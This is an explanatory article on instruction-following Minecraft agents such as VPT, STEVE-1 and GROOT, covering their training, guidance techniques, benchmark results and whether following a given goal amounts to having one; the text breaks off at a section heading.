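# Instruction-following Minecraft agents and the difference between following a goal and having one

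## The game, the pretrained model and three meanings of "goal"

STEVE-1, GROOT and several later systems are neural networks that play the video game Minecraft on instruction. A person gives the network a goal as a sentence, a short reference video or a marked image, and the network uses the game's mouse and keyboard controls to work towards it. These networks learned to play mainly by imitating recordings of people, and they set no goals of their own, which makes them a useful case for the old question of when an artificial system's behaviour counts as goal-directed. Roughly, a system is goal-directed to the degree that a tendency to bring about some outcome explains what it does. A network that fells a tree on one instruction and hunts a sheep on another seems highly goal-directed, but it might also be a very good mimic of people who had goals. Judging between these descriptions takes some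 knowledge of the game, the training methods and VPT, the model released by OpenAI in 2022 that STEVE-1 builds on.

### Minecraft as a test bed

Minecraft is a sandbox game, in which players largely decide what to do. A player walks through a randomly generated world of cubic blocks, breaks blocks to collect materials, turns the materials into tools and builds things. In survival mode, which most of the research uses, the player starts with nothing and has to eat and avoid the monsters that appear in the dark. The game has a final opponent, the Ender Dragon, but players don't have to fight it. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the game as a research platform because it has "no specific reward to maximize and no fixed storyline to follow".

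Unlike chess, Minecraft has no built-in winning condition, so researchers have to supply one. Fan and colleagues wrote several thousand, all in English. For 1,581 of them, such as obtaining one diamond, a short program can check the state of the game and return success or failure. Success at another 1,560, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", is a matter of judgement, so Fan and colleagues estimate it with a model trained on Minecraft videos.

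The task researchers have used most is making the chain of items that leads to a diamond pickaxe. The player punches trees for logs, turns the logs into planks, and makes sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone, then uses the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into iron for the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, measured how long proficient human players took to reach points along this chain.

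| Item | What the player needs first | Median time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | Planks | 50 seconds | about 970 |
| Wooden tools | Crafting table, planks, sticks | 1.2 minutes | about 1,390 |
| Stone tools | Wooden pickaxe, cobblestone | 2.3 minutes | about 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Iron pickaxe, three diamonds, two sticks | over 20 minutes | 24,000 or more |

Researchers can treat this chain as one long task or cut it into pieces. *EviCraft* (2026), a benchmark, cuts it into stages. In one stage the agent starts with three oak logs and the instruction "Obtain a wooden pickaxe", and in a later one it starts with an iron pickaxe and is told to obtain a diamond one. A person has already ordered these steps, whereas an agent that receives only the last instruction in an empty world has to work out the order itself.

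The controls add to the difficulty. Baker and colleagues gave their models the same interface as a human player. The models received an image of the screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and used a mouse and keyboard to take 20 actions a second. To collect a single log while already facing a tree, the player must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. A program that pressed or released the button at random at each step would succeed with probability (1/2)^60, which is less than one in a billion billion. Several earlier projects avoided this problem by compressing such sequences into one command. The human interface has since become common in this research. *GROW* (2026), for example, reports experiments on a benchmark of over 800 tasks, with only screen images as input and mouse and keyboard commands as output.

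### Policies, and how researchers train them

A *policy* is a network that maps what an agent has observed to probabilities over its next action. When the agent faces an oak, the policy might assign 80% to holding the attack button, 15% to stepping forward and 5% to all other actions. The software draws one action from these probabilities, the game advances by a twentieth of a second, and the cycle repeats.

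*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. If o₁, …, o_t are the frames up to time t and a_t is the action the human player took, training adjusts the policy π so as to minimise the sum over all time steps of

−log π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t).

If the recorded player kept hitting an oak, training makes the policy more likely to hit in similar views. A policy that predicts key presses well will usually collect wood, because the recorded players did, but training rewards only accurate prediction, not collecting wood.

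In *reinforcement learning*, the agent plays, a reward function written by the researchers gives it points for certain events, and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more probable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that rewarding only the diamond works badly because an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before any reward arrives, which makes it very hard to work out which of them helped. Researchers therefore reward intermediate steps. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), where the task is to make an iron pickaxe, the rewards include 1 point for each of the first four logs, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 20 for a stone pickaxe and 30 for the iron pickaxe, up to a total of 140. Logs after the fourth earn nothing, so the agent can't keep raising its reward by chopping trees.

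An *instruction-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an extra input, so it can behave differently in the same scene depending on the goal. Much of the literature calls it a goal-conditioned policy and writes it π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s under goal g. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent on a grassy plain with trees and sheep, which must collect logs under one goal and hunt sheep under the other.

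Cai and colleagues also compared two versions of the experiment. In one, both tasks took place on the same kind of plain. In the other, the sheep task always started on a snowy plain, where the terrain was about as difficult but looked different. Policies cloned from successful play did clearly worse in the first version. In the second, the network could identify the task from the snow and ignore the goal input. Success at a task therefore can't establish that the instruction produced the behaviour unless the scene leaves the goal open.

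Comparisons between policies often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

with the sum running over all actions a. Suppose that in front of the oak policy P puts 90% on attacking and 10% on anything else, while Q splits evenly. Then KL(P, Q) is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the policies agreed exactly. The order matters: KL(Q, P) for the same two policies is about 0.51. Baker and colleagues used this quantity as a penalty in reward training, to keep a policy near its pretrained version.

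### Video PreTraining step by step

The web holds an enormous amount of Minecraft footage, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs that information. VPT is a method for recovering it.

Baker and colleagues first hired freelancers to play the game while software recorded the video and every key press and mouse movement. In most sessions, the freelancers were told only to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would", though some were told to gather as much wood as they could. The researchers used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that takes 128 frames of video at once, or 6.4 seconds of play, and estimates the action at each frame. On recordings not used in training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

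The inverse dynamics model's task is much easier than a policy's because its input includes what happened next. If the view swings to the left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left. A policy must predict the movement before it occurs, and that depends on whether the player wants the tree on the left or the cave on the right. Baker and colleagues found the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy, and estimated that 100 hours of contractor play, about $2,000 worth, would have been nearly as good as the full set.

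The team then collected about 270,000 hours of video by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Much of it was unusable because it came from other game modes or had logos or the player's face over the picture. The team paid workers to sort 8,800 still images into clean and unclean, trained a classifier on the result and kept about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame with a probable action. For each stretch of 128 frames, the team kept only the labels in the middle, where the model had both earlier and later frames as context.

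Finally, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the labelled videos by ordinary behavioural cloning. Its architecture was nearly the same as the inverse dynamics model's, but it could not see future frames. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

People playing Minecraft do nothing in 35% of frames, while they wait for a furnace, think, or get a drink. Early cloned policies exaggerated this and often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues deleted the idle frames from the training data. The finished policy's constant activity results partly from this deletion, so an observer should be cautious about interpreting it as eagerness to achieve something.

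The result was a policy that gathers wood and occasionally makes a crafting table without any instruction. Its creators acknowledge that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". The policy's only input is the past frames, so there is no place to put a request. A preliminary experiment that added the speech from the videos as an input made the policy weakly steerable. The 70,000 hours of video are full of people trying to do things, and some of that presumably shapes the network's predictions, but a user of VPT can't choose among those purposes. STEVE-1 and GROOT set out to fill that gap.

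VPT's results were firsts in 2022, but agents have since gone further in the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a run in which four copies of a general-purpose language-model agent from Google DeepMind received one objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon. They achieved it on the Easy setting after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The agents wrote short programs to move the character, and they read text reports of what had happened. Because they did not use a mouse and keyboard, the run doesn't measure the skill at those controls that VPT learned. It does show how far a system can now pursue a single given objective in Minecraft.

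### Given, trained-in and self-chosen goals

In the work described so far, "goal" covers at least three different things.

A *given goal* is one that somebody supplies from outside at run time, such as "hunt sheep" for Cai and colleagues' agent on the plain. It lasts as long as the input does, and a user who replaces it with "collect logs" should get different behaviour from the same network a moment later.

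A *trained-in goal* is an outcome that training has made a policy tend towards, whatever the instruction. For example, Baker and colleagues continued training a version of VPT with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting policy still has no input for requests, but it works through the chain of items anyway and crafts the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

A *self-chosen goal* is one that the system generates or selects. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to build such systems, called autotelic from the Greek for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent in a new Minecraft world might choose to reach the top of a nearby hill, try to get there, score its own attempt and then choose a harder goal. Voyager, a language-model agent that writes Minecraft programs,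 comes fairly close, since an automatic curriculum rather than a person sets its next task. The Argon run is harder to classify. The dragon was a given goal, but nobody told the agents to build shelters against monsters or split up the work, and they chose those intermediate aims among themselves.

Colas and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a representation of a future object that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. For machines, they turn this into a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is the *goal embedding*, the vector of numbers that represents the goal inside the network, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. The definition doesn't require the agent to choose its own goal. Colas and colleagues accept that agents with externally supplied goals represent goals, and reserve only the word "autotelic" for agents that set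 their own.

An instruction-conditioned policy trained purely by imitation only partly fits this definition. It has the embedding, but cloning never uses a measure of progress. The network might develop one if it helped to predict what human players do next, but the training gives no direct reason to expect it. *AI Finds A Way* describes Minecraft as forcing an agent to develop a hierarchy of sub-goals. That may be true of people and planners, but it is a hypothesis for a cloned policy, which could get some way along the chain by continuing each scene as a typical player would.

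A system can be good at pursuing the goals it is given without choosing any of its own. Whether it counts as goal-directed depends largely on whether one considers only its behaviour or also where the goal comes from. If it is enough that changing the instruction reliably changes the outcome, including in scenes that leave the goal open, then a good instruction-follower qualifies, and experiments can measure to what degree. If the system must also be committed to the goal as its own, then a goal that disappears along with the instruction looks more like a setting on a machine, however high the success rate.

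## STEVE-1: training a policy to follow text

The simplest way to let a user direct VPT is to give it an input for requests. Baker and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment, using the commentary that many players record over their videos. A player who says "Let's go chop some trees to make a wooden axe" has in effect labelled the next minute of footage. A policy trained on such remarks and the footage might later act on a similar sentence from a user.

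### Captions as instructions

About 17,000 hours of the VPT footage came with closed captions. The team cut it into 30-second chunks and labelled every frame in a chunk with all the captions from that chunk, plus one line before and one after. An OpenAI text model turned the words into a vector, a small network processed the vector, and the policy added the result to its internal representation of each frame. The team then continued training a mid-sized version of VPT by behavioural cloning for four passes over the captioned footage.

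Baker and colleagues gave the policy seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect dirt", and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. The agent travelled farther from its starting point when given the sentences about exploring and finding water, and it collected more of the named item when given those about seeds, wood and dirt. The team couldn't steer it towards flowers or hunting, and "I'm going to make a house" didn't make its behavior look more like house-building than the other sentences did. In a separate test, the agent had a crafting window open and was told which item to make. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, it often made the stronger stone one if it had the materials, as most players would. The team judged the steerability "too weak to be practically useful".

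The training objective probably explains part of this. Cloning teaches a policy to use the caption only where it helps predict the next action, and the frames alone already predict most actions well. Captions are also a poor guide to what the player is doing. Players joke, greet their viewers and talk about the next episode while they chop wood, and every frame in a chunk gets the same caption, whether the player acts before or after saying the words.

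### MineCLIP and the goal embedding

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, made almost no use of spoken commentary in training their policy. They specified goals by short video clips, which any recording supplies in huge numbers, and trained a separate small model to turn a sentence into the same kind of specification. They took this division of labour from the method behind DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. If y is the sentence, z the goal embedding and τ the play that follows, then

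p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) · p(τ | z).

The first factor on the right is the *text-to-goal model*, which produces a goal embedding from the sentence. The second is the policy, which acts on the embedding without access to the sentence.

Both parts rely on MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues trained on more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft, 33 years of footage in all. MineCLIP turns both text and 16-frame clips, which cover less than a second of play, into vectors of the same kind. Training pulls a clip's vector towards the vector of the words spoken over it and away from the vectors of unrelated words. Afterwards, the closeness of a sentence's vector to a clip's vector indicates how well the two match.

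Fan and colleagues used this closeness as a reward for reinforcement learning. An agent told to hunt a cow received more reward when its recent frames were closer to the instruction. It succeeded in 83.5% of cow-hunting episodes, compared with 48.3% for an agent trained on a hand-written reward, but at hunting sheep it succeeded in only 8.1%, compared with 41.9%. According to Lifshitz and colleagues, the agent could not do tasks beyond the 12 it was trained on without more reward training. STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP only to produce goal embeddings, and its policy is trained without the closeness score or any other reward.

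The change to VPT's architecture is small. VPT first converts each frame into a vector x_t and then passes the sequence of vectors to a transformer, which predicts the next action. STEVE-1 replaces x_t with

x_t + Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both of which training adjusts. This is the same place at which VPT's text experiment added its captions, so STEVE-1's advantage has to come mainly from the goals it trained on and the way it uses them at run time.

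### Labelling play with what happened next

Training an instruction-conditioned policy by imitation requires recordings labelled with the player's goal at each moment. Writing these labels by hand is slow and expensive. *Hindsight relabelling* avoids the work by treating whatever the player reached later as the goal of the frames before it. Lifshitz and colleagues developed a version that packs several goals into one stretch of play.

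1. Draw a segment of 640 frames, or 32 seconds, from a recording.
2. From the start of the segment, jump ahead by a random number of frames between 15 and 200. Suppose the jump lands on frame 90, where the player is breaking a log.
3. Compute the MineCLIP embedding of the clip at frame 90, and attach it as the goal to all the frames up to that point.
4. Jump ahead again, say to frame 250, where the player is opening the inventory. The embedding of that clip becomes the goal of frames 91 to 250. Continue to the end of the segment.

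A segment contains about six goals on average, so the policy trains on sudden changes of goal as well as on the goals themselves. The loss is the behavioural cloning loss used for VPT with the goals as an extra input, the average over all frames of

−log π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, z₁, …, z_t).

A "goal" here is only a label for something that happened, whether or not the player intended it. If a player digs for stone, falls into a cave and stares at the lava for a second, the footage may become a demonstration of how to reach a view of lava. Lifshitz and colleagues randomly chose which moments to use as goals, partly for simplicity and partly to cover a wide range of reachable goals. Every demonstration succeeds by construction, so training includes no failed attempts at a labelled goal.

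The labels mostly omit the players' intentions. Of the 54 million frames of training data, 39 million came from contractors' recordings for VPT, in sessions where they were building houses or trying to get a diamond pickaxe. Each label covers at most the next ten seconds, so it can represent placing a plank but hardly building the house. The other 15 million frames, more than a quarter of the total, had no human player. Lifshitz and colleagues generated them by running various VPT models, which had no goal input, and used the frames as demonstrations of reaching goals. At random moments they swapped one model for another, reset its memory or turned the agent to face a new direction, because training on abrupt changes of activity makes the finished policy easier to redirect.

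Bayes' rule shows what the policy would learn from such data if it imitated it perfectly. For an action a, past frames o and goal z,

π(a | o, z) ∝ π(a | o) · p(z | o, a).

The first factor is the default behaviour, the probability of the action when nobody specifies a goal. The second is the probability that a clip like z soon followed in the recordings when the player took action a in that situation. A perfect imitator would favour actions that tended to precede the goal in recorded play. These are often the actions that bring the goal about, since people who break logs have usually walked up to a tree. But the two can differ when the recorded players seldom took the best route.

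### From a sentence to a goal embedding

At this stage the policy accepts only video clips as goals. MineCLIP places a sentence near a matching clip, and the text-to-goal model maps the sentence's embedding to one for such a clip. To train it, Lifshitz and colleagues wrote about 2,000 short instructions for randomly chosen 16-frame clips from their data, which totaled 27 minutes of video, or 0.06% of the full dataset. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate 8,000 more instructions. For each of the 10,000 sentences, they searched 1,000 episodes for the five clips with the closest MineCLIP embeddings, which added 50,000 pairs.

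The model is a small conditional variational autoencoder, a network that produces a range of plausible outputs for one input. "Chop a tree" fits many clips, with different trees and different light, and the network represents this variety with a random code. Its loss has two terms. The first penalises errors in predicting the clip's embedding from the code and the text embedding. The second, a KL divergence, keeps the codes close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution, so that at run time the software can draw a new code from that distribution and get a reasonable goal embedding.

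Many of the goal clips found by the automatic search showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and when given such a clip, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. To fix this, Lifshitz and colleagues used the clip from eight frames later, when the block was more likely to break. The problem suggests that the policy responds to goal embeddings literally. It reproduced the appearance of the clip, including the intact block, whereas a person would assume the player was trying to break it.

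Most of STEVE-1's language ability comes from MineCLIP. Lifshitz and colleagues deleted every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained the text-to-goal model. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, though its performance dropped slightly across all tasks. They also removed the text-to-goal model and trained the policy directly on text embeddings, either alone or mixed with video embeddings. Both versions performed worse than the original.

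Lifshitz and colleagues report that training STEVE-1 cost $60 in rented computing, about 1% of what VPT's pretraining had needed. They attribute most of the agent's skill to VPT.

### Classifier-free guidance

Even when given a goal embedding, the policy often ignored it and fell back on its default behaviour, much as VPT had done with captions. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this at run time with a technique from image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the technique to make an image generator follow its label, such as a breed of dog, more closely without training a separate classifier to check the result. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to generate images both with and without the label by deleting the label at random during training. To generate an image, they computed both predictions and moved the labelled one further away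 from the unlabelled one.

STEVE-1 does the same with actions. During training, the software removes the goal embedding with probability 0.1, so the one network also learns the default behaviour. At each step of play it produces two sets of *logits*, the raw scores that a network assigns to actions before the software converts them into probabilities. The policy then acts on

(1 + λ) · f(o, z) − λ · f(o),

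where f(o, z) are the logits with the goal, f(o) are the logits without it, and λ is a number that the user sets. At λ = 0 the policy simply uses the logits with the goal.

Suppose the agent has only two actions, dig and walk on, and the user has asked for dirt. Without the goal, the logits for (dig, walk on) are (0, 2). The software converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, which gives digging a probability of 12%. With the goal, the logits are (1, 2) and the probability of digging rises to 27%, but the agent would still walk on about three times out of four. With λ = 5, the guided logit for digging is 6 × 1 − 5 × 0 = 6, and for walking on it is 6 × 2 − 5 × 2 = 2, so the agent digs with a probability of 98%.

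| λ | Guided logits (dig, walk on) | Probability of digging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 50% |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 73% |
| 5 | (6, 2) | 98% |

The logit for walking on stays at 2 throughout because the goal made no difference to it. If the goal made no difference to any action, the formula would return the default behaviour for any λ. Guidance can therefore only magnify the influence, however weak, that the instruction already has on the policy.

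In terms of the Bayes formula above, guidance raises the second factor to a higher power:

π_guided(a | o, z) ∝ π(a | o) · p(z | o, a)^(1+λ).

In the example, the goal clip is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to follow digging as walking on. The default behaviour favours walking on by a factor of e², about 7.4, so without guidance walking on remains more likely. With λ = 5 the goal's factor becomes e⁶, about 400, which outweighs the default. Ho and Salimans interpret guidance for images in the same way, with the two predictions together acting as an implicit classifier. They warn that a classifier derived from an imperfect model may be poor, so its usefulness has to be tested by experiment.

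With a well-chosen λ, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times more dirt, 15 times more wood and 23 times more seeds than at λ = 0, and travelled 1.7 times farther. Distance improved the least, presumably because VPT already tends to run around by default. Wood and dirt collection peaked at λ between about 5 and 7 and then fell. Ho and Salimans had found a comparable trade-off in image generation, where stronger guidance makes each picture a clearer instance of its label but makes the pictures less varied. In a game, very strong guidance may also magnify errors in the difference between the two sets of logits, though Lifshitz and colleagues don't test this explanation.

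Without guidance, a policy trained with the goal removed a tenth of the time did only slightly worse on a few measures than one trained with the goal always present. Only the policy trained with removal can use guidance, and with λ = 3 it collected two to three times more items than the other.

Guidance complicates the description of STEVE-1 as an imitator. At λ = 0 the policy approximates what players did in the seconds before reaching the goal, but at λ = 5 it digs far more consistently than those players would have in the same scene. A good part of this consistency comes from λ, which the user can set to zero, though an observer who saw only the guided agent might attribute it to a firm purpose.

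### How well STEVE-1 follows instructions

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the agent on 11 tasks that a player can do in one step within the first two and a half minutes of a game, such as chopping a tree, looking at the sky or going for a swim. They ran ten episodes of 3,000 actions for each instruction, always in the same ten randomly generated worlds. A program recorded how far the agent travelled and the most logs, seeds and dirt blocks it held at any time.

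Given the relevant text instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times more dirt, 4.9 times more wood and 22 times more seeds than a version of VPT without instructions, and travelled 4.3 times farther. The dirt figure is so large partly because VPT without instructions picks up very little dirt. The captioned version of VPT is a better baseline. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times more dirt, 4.4 times more wood and 8.1 times more seeds than that version, and travelled 2.2 times farther. This comparison isn't exact, since Lifshitz and colleagues took the older figures from the VPT paper, which reports averages over 1,000 episodes instead of ten. The older episodes were also twice as long, which should have favoured VPT.

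How much STEVE-1 collects depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. The table gives the average number of dirt blocks it collected after different instructions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Instruction | Dirt blocks |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
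| "get dirt" followed by four similar requests, such as "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

To a person, the last two instructions mean much the same thing, but the agent collected almost three times as much dirt with the longer one. The best instruction for seeds similarly included "break tall grass", "punch the ground" and running around in circles, as well as collecting seeds. Such prompts describe how a player moves while gathering seeds at least as much as they describe the seeds, which fits a policy whose goals in training were clips of play.

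Goals like "go swimming" can't be scored by counting items, as collecting dirt or wood can, so Lifshitz and colleagues first used MineCLIP to measure how close each episode came, at its closest point, to each goal's embedding. For nine of the 11 goals, when specified by video, the agent came closest to the goal in the episodes where it had been given that goal. It mixed up digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. Because MineCLIP had also supplied the goals, it is not an independent measure, and the researchers also reviewed the same recordings by eye. The next table shows how often the agent did what the goal clip showed, and the other behaviour they saw most often in the same runs.

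| Goal clip | Did it | Most frequent other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dig a hole | 100% | collected dirt, 90% |
| Get dirt | 100% | dug, 100% |
| Look at the sky | 100% | opened the inventory, 100% |
| Open the inventory | 100% | looked at the sky, 50% |
| Break wood | 100% | broke leaves, 90% |
| Explore | 100% | swam, 90% |
| Swim | 80% | explored, 100% |
| Break leaves | 70% | looked at the sky, 80% |
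| Collect seeds | 50% | dug, 100% |
| Go underwater | 40% | explored and swam, 70% each |
| Break a flower | 20% | swam, 70% |

Some of the entries on the right are by-products, since a player who digs collects dirt. Others suggest that the goal embeddings don't clearly separate some activities. The agent opened its inventory in every run where the clip showed the sky, and it dug in every run where the clip showed someone collecting seeds. With ten runs for each goal, a difference of 10 or 20 points means little.

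Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 "robustly" completes 12 of 13 tasks. The 13 are these 11 plus two longer tasks, for which they gave the agent the steps one after another. If the flower task is the one failure, they are counting the seed and underwater tasks as robust, though the agent succeeded at them half the time or less. Text goals often worked worse than video goals, either because the text-to-goal model loses part of the meaning or because a sentence is less specific than a clip.

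Distance travelled and seed collection stopped improving after about 20 million frames of training data. The amounts of wood and dirt collected hardly changed until about 60 million frames, then rose quickly. Lifshitz and colleagues saw no skill get worse with more data.

### Control by the instruction and pursuit of the outcome

These tests avoid the problem that Cai and colleagues demonstrated with their snowy plain, where the policy could tell from the scene which task to do. STEVE-1 received different instructions in the same ten worlds, so differences in the results must come from the instructions or from chance, and many are too large for chance. Instructions also suppress behaviour, so that when the instruction had nothing to do with wood, for example, the agent collected less wood than VPT does without any instruction. The instruction therefore controls what the policy does, at least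 for activities that take a few seconds.

STEVE-1's errors give some reason to doubt that it is pursuing an outcome. When prompted with a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. An earlier version with less training, asked to look up and punch a tree for a log, often looked up and punched the air. Lifshitz and colleagues note that such loose generalisation helps when the exact target is out of reach, and that it became less common with more data. Both errors resemble the requested activity without producing its result, whereas a player who wanted the log would have noticed that there was no tree.

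In training, no goal label lies more than 200 frames ahead, and performance declined when Lifshitz and colleagues allowed labels up to 300 or 400 frames ahead. During a test, the user's instruction stays in place for 3,000 frames, 15 times as long as any training goal. A training goal also gives way to the next one as soon as the player reaches it, so the data contain no examples of what to do after success. An agent that digs for two and a half minutes may be behaving, at every moment, like a player who is a few seconds from a clip of digging. The total of 26.7 blocks would then be the sum of many short stretches of imitation, and the agent would have no representation of an amount to reach.

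A test that separates these possibilities has to keep the outcome the same but change how the agent can reach it. A researcher could, for instance, put the agent next to a chest full of dirt, or on a stone platform it must first climb down from. A policy that tends towards having dirt would sometimes take it from the chest, while one that tends towards digging would ignore the chest and, on the platform, might strike at the stone. STEVE-1's training gives more reason to expect digging, because the recorded players seldom got their dirt from chests. Lifshitz and colleagues ran their tests in ordinary worlds, where digging is how one gets dirt, so the two kinds of policy would have scored the same.

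## GROOT and later agents: goals shown as video or marked on an image

STEVE-1's goal is a clip of less than a second, taken from the moment the player reaches some result. A clip that short can show a finished wall, but not the order in which the player laid the blocks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave their agent, GROOT, a longer reference video that shows the activity itself. Some of them also worked on the sheep and logs experiment, and the team later built GROOT-2 and ROCKET-2, which specify goals in other ways.

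GROOT's policy uses VPT's transformer architecture but not its trained weights. Cai and colleagues trained the policy from scratch on the roughly 2,000 hours of contractor play recorded for VPT, and only the image encoder was pretrained. Unlike STEVE-1, GROOT is not a steered version of VPT. It never trained on the 70,000 hours of web video used for VPT, so its habits come from the contractors' recordings.

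### A hidden goal that helps predict the player

Cai and colleagues illustrate their method with a player who stands on grassland, holding an axe, in front of a tree. In the recordings, some players chop the tree and others walk around it to explore. Predicting the next few seconds of video requires knowing which of these the player is doing and how the game responds to each key press. The game responds the same way to every player, so only the player's choice remains to be learned. Cai and colleagues call this choice the goal, and they turn the prediction problem into a training objective in three steps.

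1. Split a recorded clip at time t into the past, s₀…s_t, and the future, s_{t+1}…s_T. Training should make log p(future | past) as large as possible.

2. Introduce a hidden variable g that stands for the goal. Adding up the probabilities over every possible g is impractical, so Cai and colleagues maximise a quantity that can never exceed the one they want:

log p(future | past) ≥ E[log p(future | past, g)] − KL(q(g | whole clip), p(g | past)).

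Here q is a *video encoder*, a network that infers a distribution over g from the whole clip, and E is the average over values of g drawn from that distribution. The *goal prior*, p(g | past), is a second network that predicts a distribution over g from only the frames seen so far.

3. Replace the prediction of frames with the prediction of actions. The next frame depends on the player's action and on the game's response, and the response doesn't depend on anything the policy learns, so it drops out as a constant. An inverse dynamics model can supply the actions when a video lacks them. The contractors' recordings already include them.

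The resulting loss for a clip is

Σ_t −log π(a_t | s₁, …, s_t, g) + 0.01 · Σ_t KL(q(g | whole clip), p(g | s₀, …, s_t)),

with g drawn from q. The left-hand sum is the behavioural cloning loss with a goal as an extra input. The right-hand sum, the KL term, keeps the goal inferred from the whole clip close to what the goal prior could have guessed at each moment.

The tree example roughly shows what the KL term does. Suppose the goal prior, looking only at the player in front of the tree, gives "chop" and "walk round" 50% each, and the encoder, having watched the whole clip, gives "chop" 99%. The divergence is then 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), about 0.64. A second later the player has stepped towards the trunk, the goal prior gives "chop" 90%, and the divergence falls to about 0.07. The KL term therefore becomes small when the player's behaviour makes the hidden variable obvious,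 but stays large if the variable records every small turn of the mouse, because nobody could have guessed those turns.

Without this KL penalty, the encoder could pass the policy a compressed list of the key presses in the clip. The policy would then predict them almost perfectly while making little use of the scene. Cai and colleagues trained a version without the penalty and found that the full version collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood, but was no better at using a bow. They suggest that finding trees or diving for seagrass requires skills that carry over to new terrain, while drawing a bow is the same everywhere.

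In GROOT, a "goal" is whatever hidden variable best predicts the player's actions without too large a KL penalty. It might correspond to "chop this tree", but it could also capture a player's habit of sprinting or circling to the left. The training objective doesn't require it to represent an outcome or the player's intention. STEVE-1's goal labels at least refer to something that came later in the recording, whereas GROOT's encoder takes as input the same 128 frames whose actions the policy must predict, so its goals can describe how the player moves as easily as what the player achieves.

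At run time, a user supplies a reference video of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The encoder turns it into a single goal embedding, which extra attention layers in each transformer block feed to the policy as it plays. Cai and colleagues also tried three embeddings per video, but this made five of six test measures worse. The goal prior is not used when a user supplies a video. Software could instead draw a goal from the prior, which bears on the question of self-chosen goals.

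### How well GROOT follows a video

Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on 30 tasks in six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. The agent usually started with the items it needed. To enchant a sword, for example, it held an enchanting table and had the swords and minerals in its inventory. Three experienced players recorded reference videos for each task, and the team picked the best one and made sure it came from a different landscape from the test. STEVE-1 received a 16-frame clip chosen from the same recordings.

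Agents can partly succeed at many of these tasks, so the team asked people to judge the results. Students from the Minecraft project group watched pairs of recordings and used a written scale to choose the one that matched the task better. For collecting wood, approaching a tree ranks above running away, and chopping it ranks higher still. From 1,500 comparisons, the team computed Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a single number. Cai and colleagues report these ratings in their conference slides.

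| Player | Elo rating | Expected win rate against GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2034 | 76% |
| GROOT | 1829 | |
| STEVE-1 | 1679 | 30% |
| VPT | 1500 | 13% |

The win rates follow from the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. GROOT's largest leads were in building and tool use, where the procedure matters most. STEVE-1 did better at crafting, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the many crafting examples in the training data. A recording gets a higher rating if it looks more like the task, so the rating alone can't distinguish an agent that pursues the result from one that reproduces the activity.

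The team also measured success rates on nine tasks. GROOT was close to the human rate of 100% on several, including smelting food and sleeping in a bed. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at building a snow golem (two stacked snow blocks and a carved pumpkin) and 50% of attempts at making obsidian. It failed mostly because it picked the wrong item from the row at the bottom of the screen.

In some of these tasks GROOT wandered off. Cai and colleagues corrected this with a version of STEVE-1's guidance, subtracting the logits from a reference video of someone travelling freely. The best guidance strength was about 1.5, compared with about 6.5 for STEVE-1. They suspect that VPT's long training without goals left STEVE-1 with tendencies that need stronger guidance to override.

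#### Joined videos and diamonds

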